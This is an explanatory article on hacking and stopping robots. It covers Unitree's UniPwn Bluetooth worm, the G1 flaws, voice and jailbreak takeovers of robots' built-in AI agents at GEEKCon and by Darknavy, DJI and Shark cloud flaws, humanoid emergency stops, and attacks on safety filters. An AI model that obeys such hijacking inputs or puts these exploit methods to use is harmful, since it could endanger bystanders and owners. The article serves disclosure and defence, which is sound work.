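The Binghamton backdoor requires an attacker to get a tampered planner into a robot. A flaw in the maker's own software is already in every unit, so the attacker doesn't have to install anything first. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found such flaws in robot dogs and humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree, and a customer found one that affected DJI's vacuum cleaners. An attacker could take over a Unitree robot by radio from nearby. The DJI customer could reach other people's vacuum cleaners in 24 countries through the company's servers.

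### UniPwn, a flaw that could spread by Bluetooth

On 20 September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an exploit that gave anyone within Bluetooth range complete control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid, as far as the magazine knew.

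The flaw was in the set-up process, in which the owner sends the robot the details of a Wi-Fi network over Bluetooth. Unitree encrypted these messages but built the same key into all the robots, so anyone who extracted the key from one could send valid messages to the others. The robots also didn't check the Wi-Fi settings they received, so an attacker could hide commands in them, and the robot would run those commands with full control of its system.

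All Unitree models, including its robot dogs and humanoids, use firmware derived from the same code, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws. Reusing code saves a maker a lot of work, but it also copies mistakes from one product to the next.

UniPwn was wormable, meaning that an infected robot could search for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over in the same way, without human help. The demonstration that Makris and Finisterre published only restarts a robot, but Makris warned that a real attacker could install a hidden program that sends out data and stops the owner from installing new firmware.

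The two researchers had first contacted Unitree in May 2025. Unitree stopped answering in July, and the researchers decided to publish. On 29 September the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would send out updates "in the near future". Makris had earlier found a backdoor in another Unitree robot dog, the Go1, and asked whether the company was planting such flaws on purpose or just careless.

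Carelessness seems the more likely explanation for UniPwn. In *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025), the robotics engineer Lin Yipei says Unitree sold most of its robot dogs for research, education and consumer use, and often shipped them with remote login and low-level control switched on to make debugging easier. Car makers usually turn such functions off before mass production. These functions are convenient in a laboratory, but the same robots now work in public. The police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2 when Makris found the flaw. He says he tried to warn them before he published it and got no reply.

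It is unclear how many robots received the promised updates. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, May 2026) covered an investigation by Benn Jordan, who ran his own commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi settings. A robot that was never updated would still have the old flaw, so this doesn't prove that Unitree's fix failed.

### Taking over a robot by talking to it

At GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai in late 2025, participants used only their voices to exploit a flaw in an internet-connected robot's built-in AI agent and take over the robot, according to Fanatical Futurist (2025). In less than three minutes, that robot infected a second one that had no internet connection. On the hackers' command, a hacked robot walked up to a mannequin on stage and punched it to the ground.

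The demonstration showed that keeping a robot offline doesn't protect it from an infected robot nearby. It is less certain how close the robots have to be. Fanatical Futurist says the infection travelled by NFC, the technology in contactless bank cards, which normally works over only a few centimetres. OODA Loop mentions only "short-range wireless signals". If the robots really used NFC, they must have been almost touching, and an owner could prevent this kind of infection by keeping them apart.

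In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu describes a similar attack on Unitree's humanoids by researchers from the security company Darknavy. It begins with a jailbreak, but the result is more serious than a harmful plan. With one spoken or typed sentence, the researchers got past the language model and took full control of the computer it runs on. They also found a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, and say that combining the two let them take over any Unitree robot connected to the internet. An attacker could do this from another country.

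Darknavy researcher Shipei Qu also demonstrated a takeover to a reporter from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. After about a minute, the light on a Unitree humanoid's head changed from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed towards the reporter, swinging its fist. According to Qiao, the attackers first take control remotely and then bypass the official controller to command the motors directly. Protections in the controller's software then have no effect.

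The hackers were experts who had studied these robots beforehand. A mannequin also can't step aside as a person can. But the hackers didn't have to teach the robots to walk or swing an arm, because the maker had already done that.

### The G1 flaws of August 2026

Olivier Laflamme spent about three months studying the Unitree G1, a humanoid that costs about $20,000. On 27 August 2026, he published two more ways to take complete control of the G1 EDU version. One required access to the robot's network, and the other began over Bluetooth and needed no password.

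UniPwn had worked because all the robots shared a key. The Bluetooth attack on the G1 used a key specific to the individual robot, which Unitree's cloud service unlocked for the owner's phone app. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the service would do this for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. Using the key and other programming errors in the robot, Laflamme could take over the computer that runs its motors, cameras and speaker.

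Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine. He also showed that a hacked G1 could attack another G1 within Bluetooth range, but tested this on only two robots in the same room. He warned that an intruder could turn off collision detection on a machine weighing about 40 kilograms, which could then run into a child.

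Unitree responded much better than it had in 2025. It added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July, about two months after Laflamme reported the problem, and he called the cooperation close to ideal. The company had set up a security department in the second half of 2025, which may explain some of the improvement. Unitree also paid Laflamme for his work, $5,000 according to Paganini and $6,700 according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (December 2026).

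The errors in the robot itself took longer to fix. When Laflamme published, no firmware version had been confirmed to remove them, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Unitree released new firmware on 1 September. Modern Robotics reports that this version should block the attack, but that Laflamme hasn't checked it. A G1 with older firmware is still at risk from anyone who saved its key before July or who gets into its owner's Unitree account.

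The July repair probably did more to stop a worm than the firmware did. An infected robot would have needed a key for each new robot it infected, and the cloud service no longer gave out keys for other people's robots. A worm might still spread among robots registered to one account if an intruder got into that account, which is a risk for a university or company that owns a group of them.

### How fast could a robot worm spread?

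Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people each infected person infects. For a robot worm, R is the average number of robots each infected robot infects before someone repairs it. The outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

A simple way to estimate R is to multiply three numbers:

R = vulnerable robots met per day × chance of infecting each one × days until repair

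Suppose that delivery robots from one maker move around a city. The numbers in this table are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a real robot worm:

| Situation | Vulnerable robots met per day | Chance of infecting each | Days until repair | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.4 | 50% | 10 | 2 | Grows |
| Twice as many robots in the city | 0.8 | 50% | 10 | 4 | Grows faster |
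| A quarter of the radio range | 0.1 | 50% | 10 | 0.5 | Dies out |
| Repair within two days | 0.4 | 50% | 2 | 0.4 | Dies out |

Range matters because a moving robot can reach everything in a strip along its route. If the range is a quarter as long, the strip is a quarter as wide, so the robot can reach a quarter as many other robots.

In the starting case, one infected robot infects two, those two infect four, and the tenth round adds 1,024 more. Each round takes at most ten days, so ten rounds would take at most about 100 days. With an R of 0.5, an attacker's first 100 infected robots would infect 50 others, those would infect 25, and the total would level off at about 200, including the first 100.

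A worm also slows down as it runs out of vulnerable robots. If half the robots in the starting case have safe firmware, each infected robot meets only half as many vulnerable ones, and R falls from 2 to 1. If R starts at 4, three quarters of the robots need safe firmware to bring it down to 1. The maker can therefore stop an outbreak without updating every robot, although the robots it misses are still open to a direct attack.

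A worm that blocked updates would be the most dangerous kind, and Makris warned that UniPwn made this possible. If blocking updates raised the repair time from 10 days to 50, R in the starting case would be 10.

Real robots aren't spread evenly, so a single value of R can mislead. A robot dog in a private house may never come near another robot, while twenty humanoids in a laboratory are within range of one another all day. A worm might infect the whole laboratory quickly and then stop spreading, unless somebody took an infected robot to a trade fair or another laboratory. Owners also differ in how they configure and update their robots, and TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that the real spread of UniPwn would depend on this. Laflamme's one successful test on two robots shows that infection is possible, but it is little evidence of how often infection would work through walls, at the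 edge of Bluetooth range or while both robots are moving.

### One login for thousands of DJI vacuum cleaners

A flaw in a maker's cloud service can expose every connected robot at once, even if the robots don't infect each other. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Spain, found such a flaw in early 2026 when he tried to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller.

A Romo and its owner's phone app both connect to DJI's servers. An app logs in with a token, a piece of data that proves the user has a valid account. Azdoufal wrote his own app and used the token for his own vacuum cleaner. DJI's server confirmed that the token was genuine but didn't restrict it to the devices he owned, as Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026) explains. He could therefore access other owners' machines without breaking any encryption.

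Azdoufal could steer strangers' vacuum cleaners, watch and listen through their cameras and microphones, and see floor plans of their homes. A device's internet address also gave its rough location. He says he tested the camera and microphone with a friend, according to Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a repost of an article from The Verge. He took his findings to The Verge instead of exploiting them, and its journalists contacted DJI.

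Reports of the number of devices differ mainly because some count only vacuum cleaners and others include power stations. Sims, in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices*, gives about 6,700 vacuum cleaners, which others round up to 7,000. The same servers also handled several thousand portable power stations, large batteries that DJI sells for homes and camping, which brought the total above 10,000. Azdoufal's login could reach all of these devices, but the figures don't show how many homes he looked into.

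DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company found the flaw in late January during a routine review, before two outside researchers reported it. DJI deployed fixes on 8 and 10 February, according to Dagens' *They paid $2,000 — then their robot vacuum could spy on them*. Another flaw let people see a Romo's video without its security PIN, and DJI fixed that by late February. DJI paid a researcher $30,000 for one discovery, DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports. DJI didn't name the researcher, but Azdoufal showed The Verge an email about the payment.

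DJI says it found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the company described the activity it detected as "primarily" researchers' testing, which leaves open who was responsible for the rest. DJI also points to three security certifications for the Romo. Such certifications help in judging a device but are weaker evidence about a server, because the maker can change the server's software at any time after the test.

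Shark's vacuum cleaners had a similar flaw. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 found that he could use the digital certificate from one machine to send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. He tested this on two vacuum cleaners he had bought. In 24 hours he also saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers, and about 674,000 of those machines gave a response linked to the command feature. Those 674,000 may have been exposed, but he didn't take them over. SharkNinja, the maker, fixed the flaw on its servers by 20 July 2026, and Modern Robotics found no public evidence that criminals had used it.

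### How much skill did the DJI discovery take?

Azdoufal used Claude Code, an AI coding tool from Anthropic, to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers and to write his own app. Reverse engineering, which means analysing a company's software without its documentation, used to take a specialist a lot of time. An AI tool can now do much of that work for a hobbyist.

Azdoufal is an engineer and was head of AI at a company that manages holiday properties, so he knew what to ask the AI tool for and how to interpret the results. A beginner might not have known either. The tool also didn't have to defeat any strong protection, because the server automatically sent him other people's data once his app connected. The case suggests that AI makes it easier to reach a badly protected server, but it is weaker evidence that AI lets beginners break into a well-protected one.

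AI tools may help makers at least as much as outsiders. A missing ownership check is a logic bug, a mistake that makes software do the wrong thing without crashing. Older automated tests are bad at finding such bugs. According to Modern Robotics, Anthropic reported in December 2026 that its Claude models had found 11 of 21 known logic bugs when researchers simply pointed them at the code. A maker can run such a search on its own server code before release, while an outsider usually doesn't have that code and has to infer the flaw from how the server responds.

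### The Ecovacs hijackings of 2024

In May 2024, strangers hijacked vacuum cleaners made by another Chinese company, Ecovacs, in several American cities. They could drive the machines and look through their cameras. That October, Australia's public broadcaster reported that a lawyer in Minnesota had heard racist abuse from his machine's speaker, and that another machine had chased its owner's dog around a house in Los Angeles.

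Ecovacs attributed the Minnesota case to "credential stuffing", in which attackers try passwords obtained from other websites. If that is right, the intruders got in one account at a time, whereas Azdoufal's single login worked for every Romo. But the Ecovacs machines also shared a weakness. Researchers had warned in 2023 that a PIN meant to protect the camera could be bypassed because only the app checked it. Owners who reused passwords would be partly to blame for the credential stuffing, but they could do nothing about the PIN flaw.

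The Ecovacs and DJI cases involved similar access, but the Ecovacs intruders wanted to frighten people, while Azdoufal reported what he found. The vacuum cleaners in both cases were too weak to do much physical damage. The same access to a humanoid would be far more dangerous, and Darknavy's claim about Unitree's cloud service suggests that it is a real possibility.

### Repairing a server and repairing every robot

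DJI's customers didn't have to do anything to get the February fixes. When a company fixes its server, every robot that uses the server is protected, even if its owner has never heard of the flaw. A large service runs on many servers, so a fix doesn't always take effect everywhere at once, and Business Standard reports that DJI's didn't.

The shared key and faulty Wi-Fi set-up behind UniPwn were inside the robots, so each robot needed a firmware update. A robot stays vulnerable if it is switched off or its owner ignores updates. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who runs a robot security company, advised Unitree owners to turn off Bluetooth and use only isolated Wi-Fi networks. This is the best temporary protection, but it can delay the repair, because a robot on a network with no internet access can't download the update and its owner has to install it another way.

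According to a February 2026 entry in the vulnerability database of the American standards agency NIST, an unauthorised person could alter Unitree's update files and the robots would still accept them. The flaw, which a proper digital signature would prevent, appeared to affect all the products Unitree was selling at the time. An owner who downloaded an update from the wrong place could install an attacker's software while trying to repair the robot.

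Flaws in robots seem to be harder to fix than flaws in other software, or at least robot makers document fewer fixes. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of publicly known flaws in December 2026. The database had confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of 255 flaws specific to robots, or about half, compared with 90% for AI software. Some makers may fix flaws without announcing it, so the true share for robots is probably higher.

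A central server makes repairs easier, but it also gives one organisation access to every robot. Sims points out that a maker's employees with the right credentials might be able to look into customers' homes. DJI says it stores data on servers in the United States, but Azdoufal still reached them from Spain. A mistake on a server can also affect a whole fleet without an attacker, as when Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan.

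As with the safety limits of factory arms, a separate circuit could require someone to press a button on a humanoid before its collision detection could be turned off. An intruder on the server could still misuse the robot, but couldn't turn off collision detection remotely.

### Has a hijacked humanoid injured anyone?

There seems to be no public record of a remotely hijacked commercial humanoid injuring anyone. In a 2025 review, Surve and colleagues found no major documented cyberattack on a humanoid. Laflamme and Darknavy later took over Unitree humanoids, but as research or demonstrations. Unitree signed the 2022 pledge against weaponizing robots, but it doesn't protect anyone from an intruder who uses the robot's own arms and weight to cause harm.

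Xu Zikai, another Darknavy researcher, told Yicai that an out-of-control robot had injured someone's foot at his company, and that a robot dog had slammed into children at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025. Qiao's article attributes neither accident to hackers, so they are evidence only that these machines can hurt people.

The lack of cases is partly because few humanoids work among the public. As with factory arms, criminals can also make more money in other ways. The researchers who found the worst flaws reported them to the makers. But some attacks may have gone unnoticed, because an intruder with full control of a robot can delete its records.

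The Robotic Hacking Community judged that 81 of the robot flaws in its database could seriously affect physical safety, though it stresses that this is its own assessment and that these are not proven attacks. Of 1,134 flaws in the database that affect robots, drones and related AI software, 897 could be exploited over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required physical access.

Some of these flaws affect the controls people would use to stop a robot. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog for armed forces and security teams, had three serious flaws in one version of its controller app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it and send it commands, including the emergency stop, without logging in. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. According to Modern Robotics, INCIBE's advisory listed no fix in early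 December 2026.

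## Why a humanoid robot is hard to stop safely

An emergency stop can be dangerous on a humanoid even when nobody has tampered with the robot. Cutting the power to a fixed arm leaves it in place, because bolts hold it to the floor and brakes hold its joints. A humanoid stays upright on two legs only while its computer keeps correcting its balance, so it falls when the power goes off.

### The energy of a fall

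The energy released in a fall is the robot's mass times gravity times the height its centre of mass drops. For a 35 kg robot, slightly lighter than the Unitree G1, and a drop of half a metre:

35 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.5 m ≈ 170 joules

If cutting the power makes the robot fall, it can hit the floor with about 170 joules of energy, as much as a 10 kg bag of cement dropped from 1.75 metres. When the robot is walking at 1 metre a second, its forward motion carries only about 18 joules, so cutting the power to stop a slow walk can release roughly ten times the energy of the walk. A larger robot, weighing 70 kg and dropping 0.8 metres, would release about 550 joules.

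If the robot lands on the floor, the floor absorbs most of this energy. A bystander hit only by an arm absorbs a small part of it, but a small child or someone kneeling beside the robot could absorb much more.

Designers have three main ways to respond to a stop command, shown here for the 35 kg robot:

| Response | What the robot does | Energy still to be released in a fall | What has to keep working |
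|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Collapses, in a direction that depends on how it was moving | About 170 joules | Nothing |
| Controlled crouch | Lowers its body, then switches off | About 50 joules, if its centre of mass still has 0.15 m to drop | Motors, sensors and balance software, until it is down |
| Continued balancing | Stops walking and stands still | About 170 joules, for as long as it stands | Motors, sensors and balance software, until somebody supports it |

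Crouching leaves the robot with the least energy, but it takes time, and a robot in mid-stride has to recover its balance first. Standing still is usually the quickest way for it to stop moving towards someone. Both depend on the robot's own software, and a problem with that software may be why someone pressed the stop button. If an intruder has taken over the motors, as researchers did with Unitree's humanoids, a command to stand still may have no effect. Cutting the power would still work, but the robot would fall.

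### Why nobody can certify the stop yet

Four engineers at Siemens tried to build a certifiable stop for a humanoid robot and identified where their attempt failed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres in which a Unitree G1 moved small cubes. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke a beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a stop command by radio.

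On an ordinary machine, the last link in such a chain is a pair of heavy switches that cut the power. In a Siemens reference design, this link has a calculated rate of 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. The G1 cell used Unitree's balance software instead of these switches, because cutting the power would have made the robot fall. Nobody has established a failure rate for that software, which ran on an ordinary computer not built to safety standards. The engineers could therefore use established methods to assess everything up to the radio command, but not what the robot did after receiving it.

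The robot's response was encouraging. The team broke the radio link in four different ways, three times each, and every time the G1 came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. But twelve successes are not much evidence for a safety function, because a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still pass twelve trials in a row 28% of the time. The team left the robot's full stopping distances for a later study.

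A robot that stops slowly also needs more space around it. Safety engineers assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, and Ding and colleagues put the worst-case time between a person breaking the light curtain's beam and the robot coming to a standstill at about 1.1 seconds. The curtain would have to stand nearly 1.8 metres from the robot, which is more than the depth of the cell, plus an allowance for arms reaching through. The 1.1-second estimate assumes normal radio delays. With the longest delay the system tolerates before it treats the link as lost, the total is closer to 1.3 seconds and the distance about 2 metres. If the robot is walking towards the person, the curtain has to be even further away.

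Stopping abruptly can knock a humanoid robot off balance, and a robot with one foot in the air generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still.

### Choosing between standing and falling

Some stops will fail whatever the software does, so it helps to predict which ones. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, a neural network trained to estimate from moment to moment the chance that a G1 could still reach a stable standing pose. If the estimate drops too low, the monitor triggers the stop early, while it is still likely to work. The network learned from simulated stops, because collecting enough failures on a real robot would wreck it.

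*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides how a humanoid robot should respond to a stop command. The system estimates the chance of a successful stop and how close the robot is to falling. It tries to stop upright only if both estimates are favourable. Otherwise it switches the joints to damping, so that they resist movement and soften the collapse.

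The team tested the upright stop on a simulated G1, starting from 179,650 poses and speeds taken from recordings of human movement. It succeeded 96.4% of the time. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres a second, but stops became much less reliable somewhere between 2 and 3. These starting points were harsher than ordinary walking, but a failure rate of several per cent would still be unacceptable in a factory arm's stop button.

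The decision rule was cautious, approving only 3.89% of the stops that were going to fail, and 99.78% of the stops it approved succeeded. If both rates apply to the same 179,650 simulated stops, the rule would have approved only about 113,000 of the 173,259 stops that worked. In the remaining third, the robot would have gone down when it could have stayed on its feet. That may be acceptable in an empty aisle, but not next to a person, whom the falling robot could injure.

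Failures were concentrated in a few movements. The researchers simulated 59 clips of walking, running, dancing and fighting, and triggered a stop near the riskiest moment of each clip ten times. The stop never failed in 45 clips, but it failed at least seven times in each of five others. A maker could therefore prevent many failed stops by forbidding fast or acrobatic movement near people, which is easier than perfecting the stop.

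### ISO 25785-1, the planned standard

ISO is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, including humanoids, robot dogs and balancing robots on wheels. Existing standards weren't enough, according to the proposal as presented by BSI, the British standards body. The standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

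In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, an early version on which ISO was consulting its members. Publication is planned for about May 2028, three years after ISO approved the project, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Carole Franklin of the American industry association A3 says in the article that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and that three years is fast for a standard. Humanoid robots are developing faster than the standard, however. The European machinery regulation will start to apply about 16 months before the planned publication date. During those months, makers will have to show that their humanoids comply without a dedicated standard for how a balancing robot should stop.

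The draft also covers only workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict public access, and it leaves out any robot whose speed and direction are entirely under a person's control. A humanoid in a home, a shop or a hospital ward would come under other standards. ISO is revising its standard for service robots, and a final draft was in the approval phase in June 2026. Standards are not laws, but as Franklin points out, customers and regulators can insist on certification.

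### How a safety filter works in one dimension

A safety filter corrects the controller's dangerous commands to keep the robot from getting too close to people, which reduces the need for emergency stops.

Suppose a robot is moving in a straight line towards a person who is standing still, and has to stay at least 0.5 metres away. The margin is the distance beyond that limit. The filter could tie the robot's speed to it:

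highest approach speed = 2 per second × (distance − 0.5 m)

| Distance to the person | Margin | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 m | −0.1 m | −0.2 m/s, so the robot has to back away |

If the controller commands a speed of 0.8 metres a second, the filter leaves the command unchanged at a distance of 1 metre and cuts it to 0.2 metres a second at 0.6 metres. It always outputs the permitted command closest to the controller's, so that the robot can keep working. Filters are attractive because they offer a mathematical guarantee that even at the highest permitted speed, the margin halves about every 0.35 seconds but never reaches zero.

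The guarantee holds only if at least one command is permitted. Suppose a second person is standing behind the robot and both people have come within 0.4 metres. The rule for the person in front requires the robot to move backwards at 0.2 metres a second or more, and the rule for the person behind requires it to move forwards at least that fast. No speed satisfies both rules, and standing still breaks both. The same problem can arise when the robot has its back to a wall and someone steps too close, because the wall blocks the retreat that the rule requires.

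People may also walk towards the robot. If someone 0.6 metres in front of it approaches at 1 metre a second, the gap must not shrink faster than 0.2 metres a second, so the robot has to back away at at least 0.8 metres a second. A humanoid may need several steps to reach that speed.

The robot's motors must also be able to brake hard enough to follow the rule. From 1 metre away at full permitted speed, the robot must at first slow down by 2 metres a second every second. If it can only brake at less than half that rate, it will cross the line even if the formula is correct. Doubling the factor in the rule from 2 to 4 would let the robot approach at 2 metres a second from the same distance, but it would have to brake four times as hard. Reducing the factor to 0.5 makes braking easy but limits the approach speed to 0.25 metres a second, which makes the robot of little use in a busy room.

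A humanoid has to satisfy many such rules at once, because its hands, elbows, head and knees can each hit something. The body part nearest to an obstacle can change during a movement, and the wrist and elbow differ in how well they can avoid it.

### Ordinary requests that defeated seven filters

Bao and colleagues showed that someone could exploit these limits without hacking the robot at the time of the attack. The attacker makes an ordinary request, such as asking a hospital robot to fetch a glass of water while it is delivering medicine. Either task would be safe alone, but the extra one can leave the robot's body in a position or at a speed from which the filter can't keep the original task safe.

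The researchers tested seven filters:

| Filter | When it corrects the robot | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Set Algorithm (SSA) | Once the robot reaches or crosses the safety limit | Escape at a fixed rate |
| Sublevel Safe Set (SSS) | Once the robot reaches or crosses the limit | Faster escape the further it is over the limit |
| Control Barrier Function (CBF) | All the time | The rule in the one-dimensional example |
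| Relaxed versions of these (R-SSA, R-SSS and R-CBF) | As in the original filter | The same, but the filter may bend a rule, at a cost, when no command satisfies all of them |
| Projected Safe Set Algorithm (p-SSA) | Once the robot reaches or crosses the limit | The smallest bending of the rules that makes a command possible, then the command closest to the requested one |

The last four exist because of conflicts like the one between two people. They always produce a command, but that command may break a safety rule, so the robot can still hit something.

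In simulations with one obstacle, the team found a successful attack on every filter. In one attack on SSA, the extra request left the arm moving so fast that the filter reacted but couldn't turn it away in time. The attack stopped working when the researchers set the filter to require a faster escape. It worked again when they raised the setting further, because the part of the arm nearest the obstacle could no longer move away as fast as the filter required. Changing the setting isn't a simple fix, because only a narrow range was safe and that range differs for each task and each arrangement of obstacles.

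The team then picked one attack at random for each filter and repeated it on a real Unitree G1. All seven failures occurred again, which rules out simulator errors as the explanation. The tests used only the upper body and a single stationary object, so they provide little evidence about a humanoid walking among people.

In a larger set of simulated scenarios, the researchers compared their automated search tool with random guessing. They claim in the abstract that the tool found three times as many attacks, but in the introduction they give 1.86 times. The results support the lower figure, with 3,277 attacks against 1,760. They also describe 35 scenarios in the text, five for each filter, but list 40 in the results, though this doesn't affect the ratio. Each search had 125 attempts per scenario, and the reported success rates of 65.5% and 35.2% fit 40 scenarios.

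The result for random guessing is arguably more worrying. In these scenarios, more than a third of the extra requests chosen at random made the robot fail, so a patient who really wanted a glass of water could cause a failure by accident. But the researchers chose the scenarios because they were vulnerable, and they do not know how common such situations are. They also counted a robot getting stuck as a failure, so not every successful attack caused a collision.

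An attacker in a real hospital would face more obstacles than the one in the study. The study assumes that he knows which filter the robot uses, how its maker has set it, where the furniture is and what task the robot is doing. He could learn some of this by buying the same model and studying it. The attack also requires the robot to accept new requests in the middle of a job. The study leaves out errors in the robot's cameras and position estimates, which could spoil a planned attack or cause a collision without one. According to Bao and colleagues, makers don't yet include these filters as standard in their humanoids, so the finding applies more to future products than to current ones.

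### Defences against badly ordered requests

The simplest defence Bao and colleagues suggest is to stop the robot from inserting new requests into tasks it has already scheduled, so the patient would get the water after the medicine round. A hospital could adopt this rule without understanding filters. The robot would work less efficiently, but an attacker would have to guess its next task in advance, which is much harder than reacting to the current one.

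A filter could also adjust its settings as the robot moves between tasks or rooms. But no existing method finds the right settings for every situation, and a filter that adjusts them badly could create new failures. The seven filters can steer a robot out of one danger and into a position with no way out because they evaluate only the next command. A filter that predicted several seconds of movement would address this cause more directly, since it could keep the robot out of such positions, but doing this reliably for a whole humanoid is still an open problem.

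Bao and colleagues also consider a monitor that halts the robot when it hits something. This has the same problem as an emergency stop, because a badly chosen halt could make the robot fall onto a person its arm had only knocked. Limits on contact force, like those for collaborative arms, would make the knock itself less harmful, whatever caused it.

### The lawsuit by Figure's former head of product safety

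On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure, which made Helix 02, sued the company in a federal court in California. The lawsuit concerns how much force a humanoid can exert and how carefully its maker tests this. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), Gruendel claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

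Gruendel alleges that in September 2025 he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull", as Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs That New Robot Could*. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), he also alleges in his complaint that the F.02 model, in impact tests, produced more than double the force needed to break an adult's skull, and that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a stainless-steel refrigerator door. That account gives the depth of the gash as three quarters of an inch (19 millimetres), but reports differ.

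Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blogger's summary of the complaint, lists further allegations that the robot didn't reliably detect people near it, that safety certifications were missing and that the company sidelined a safety roadmap. If the detection claim is true, this failure would matter as much as the robot's force, since neither a filter nor an automatic stop can protect someone the robot hasn't detected.

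Figure told CNBC that it had fired Gruendel for poor performance and would disprove his claims in court. There seem to be no published reports of a ruling or settlement, and coverage of the case largely ended in November 2025.

The claim about force is plausible, because a machine strong enough to carry heavy boxes can easily hurt someone if it swings an arm at full speed. But an impact test measures how hard a robot can hit under particular conditions, not how often it would hit anyone, and a result for the F.02 may not apply to later models. Gruendel is suing over his dismissal, so the court could decide whether Figure punished him for his warnings without deciding whether the robot is safe. If the case makes the test records public, they would be more useful to outsiders than the verdict.

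## One driving error shared by every Cruise or Waymo car

Unlike a humanoid, a car stays upright when it stops, but its software still has to choose where to stop, and a wrong choice can injure someone. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a San Francisco company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. Nobody had tampered with the car, and all of Cruise's driverless cars had the same software error. Two years later, an update caused cars from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, to drive past school buses that had stopped for children.

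### The crash in San Francisco

At about 9:30 p.m., the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both crossed the intersection. On the far side, a woman had walked into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

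The most detailed account is in two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one on the technical causes by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise paid for both and blacked out parts of Exponent's, but Exponent worked from the car's own recordings. Times in this table are relative to the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian:

| Time | What happened | What the Cruise car's software did |
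|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h | Tracked both correctly and continued at 28 km/h |
| −1.17 s | She came off the Nissan's roof | Was already losing track of her at times |
| −0.78 s | She landed in the Cruise car's lane | Did not yet brake |
| −0.25 s | She lay in front of the car | Detected an obstacle, braked and steered slightly right |
| 0 | The car hit her at about 30 km/h | Detected a collision but classed it as a side impact |
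| +1.78 s | The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second | Prepared to move to the roadside |
| +1.83 s | The car moved off again and dragged her | Carried out the move |
| +5.8 s | The car was still moving | Detected a mismatch in wheel speeds and ordered a stop |
| +8.8 s | The car stopped for good, about 6 metres further on | Stayed stopped |

The software had predicted the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian, but its planning did not allow for a collision between them. To avoid her completely, the Cruise car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed. Braking slightly later could still have softened the impact, though Exponent didn't calculate by how much. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

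The more serious error came after the impact. To choose a response, the software had to identify which part of the car had hit something, and it inferred this from the object's last recorded position. That position came from laser sensors, which could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

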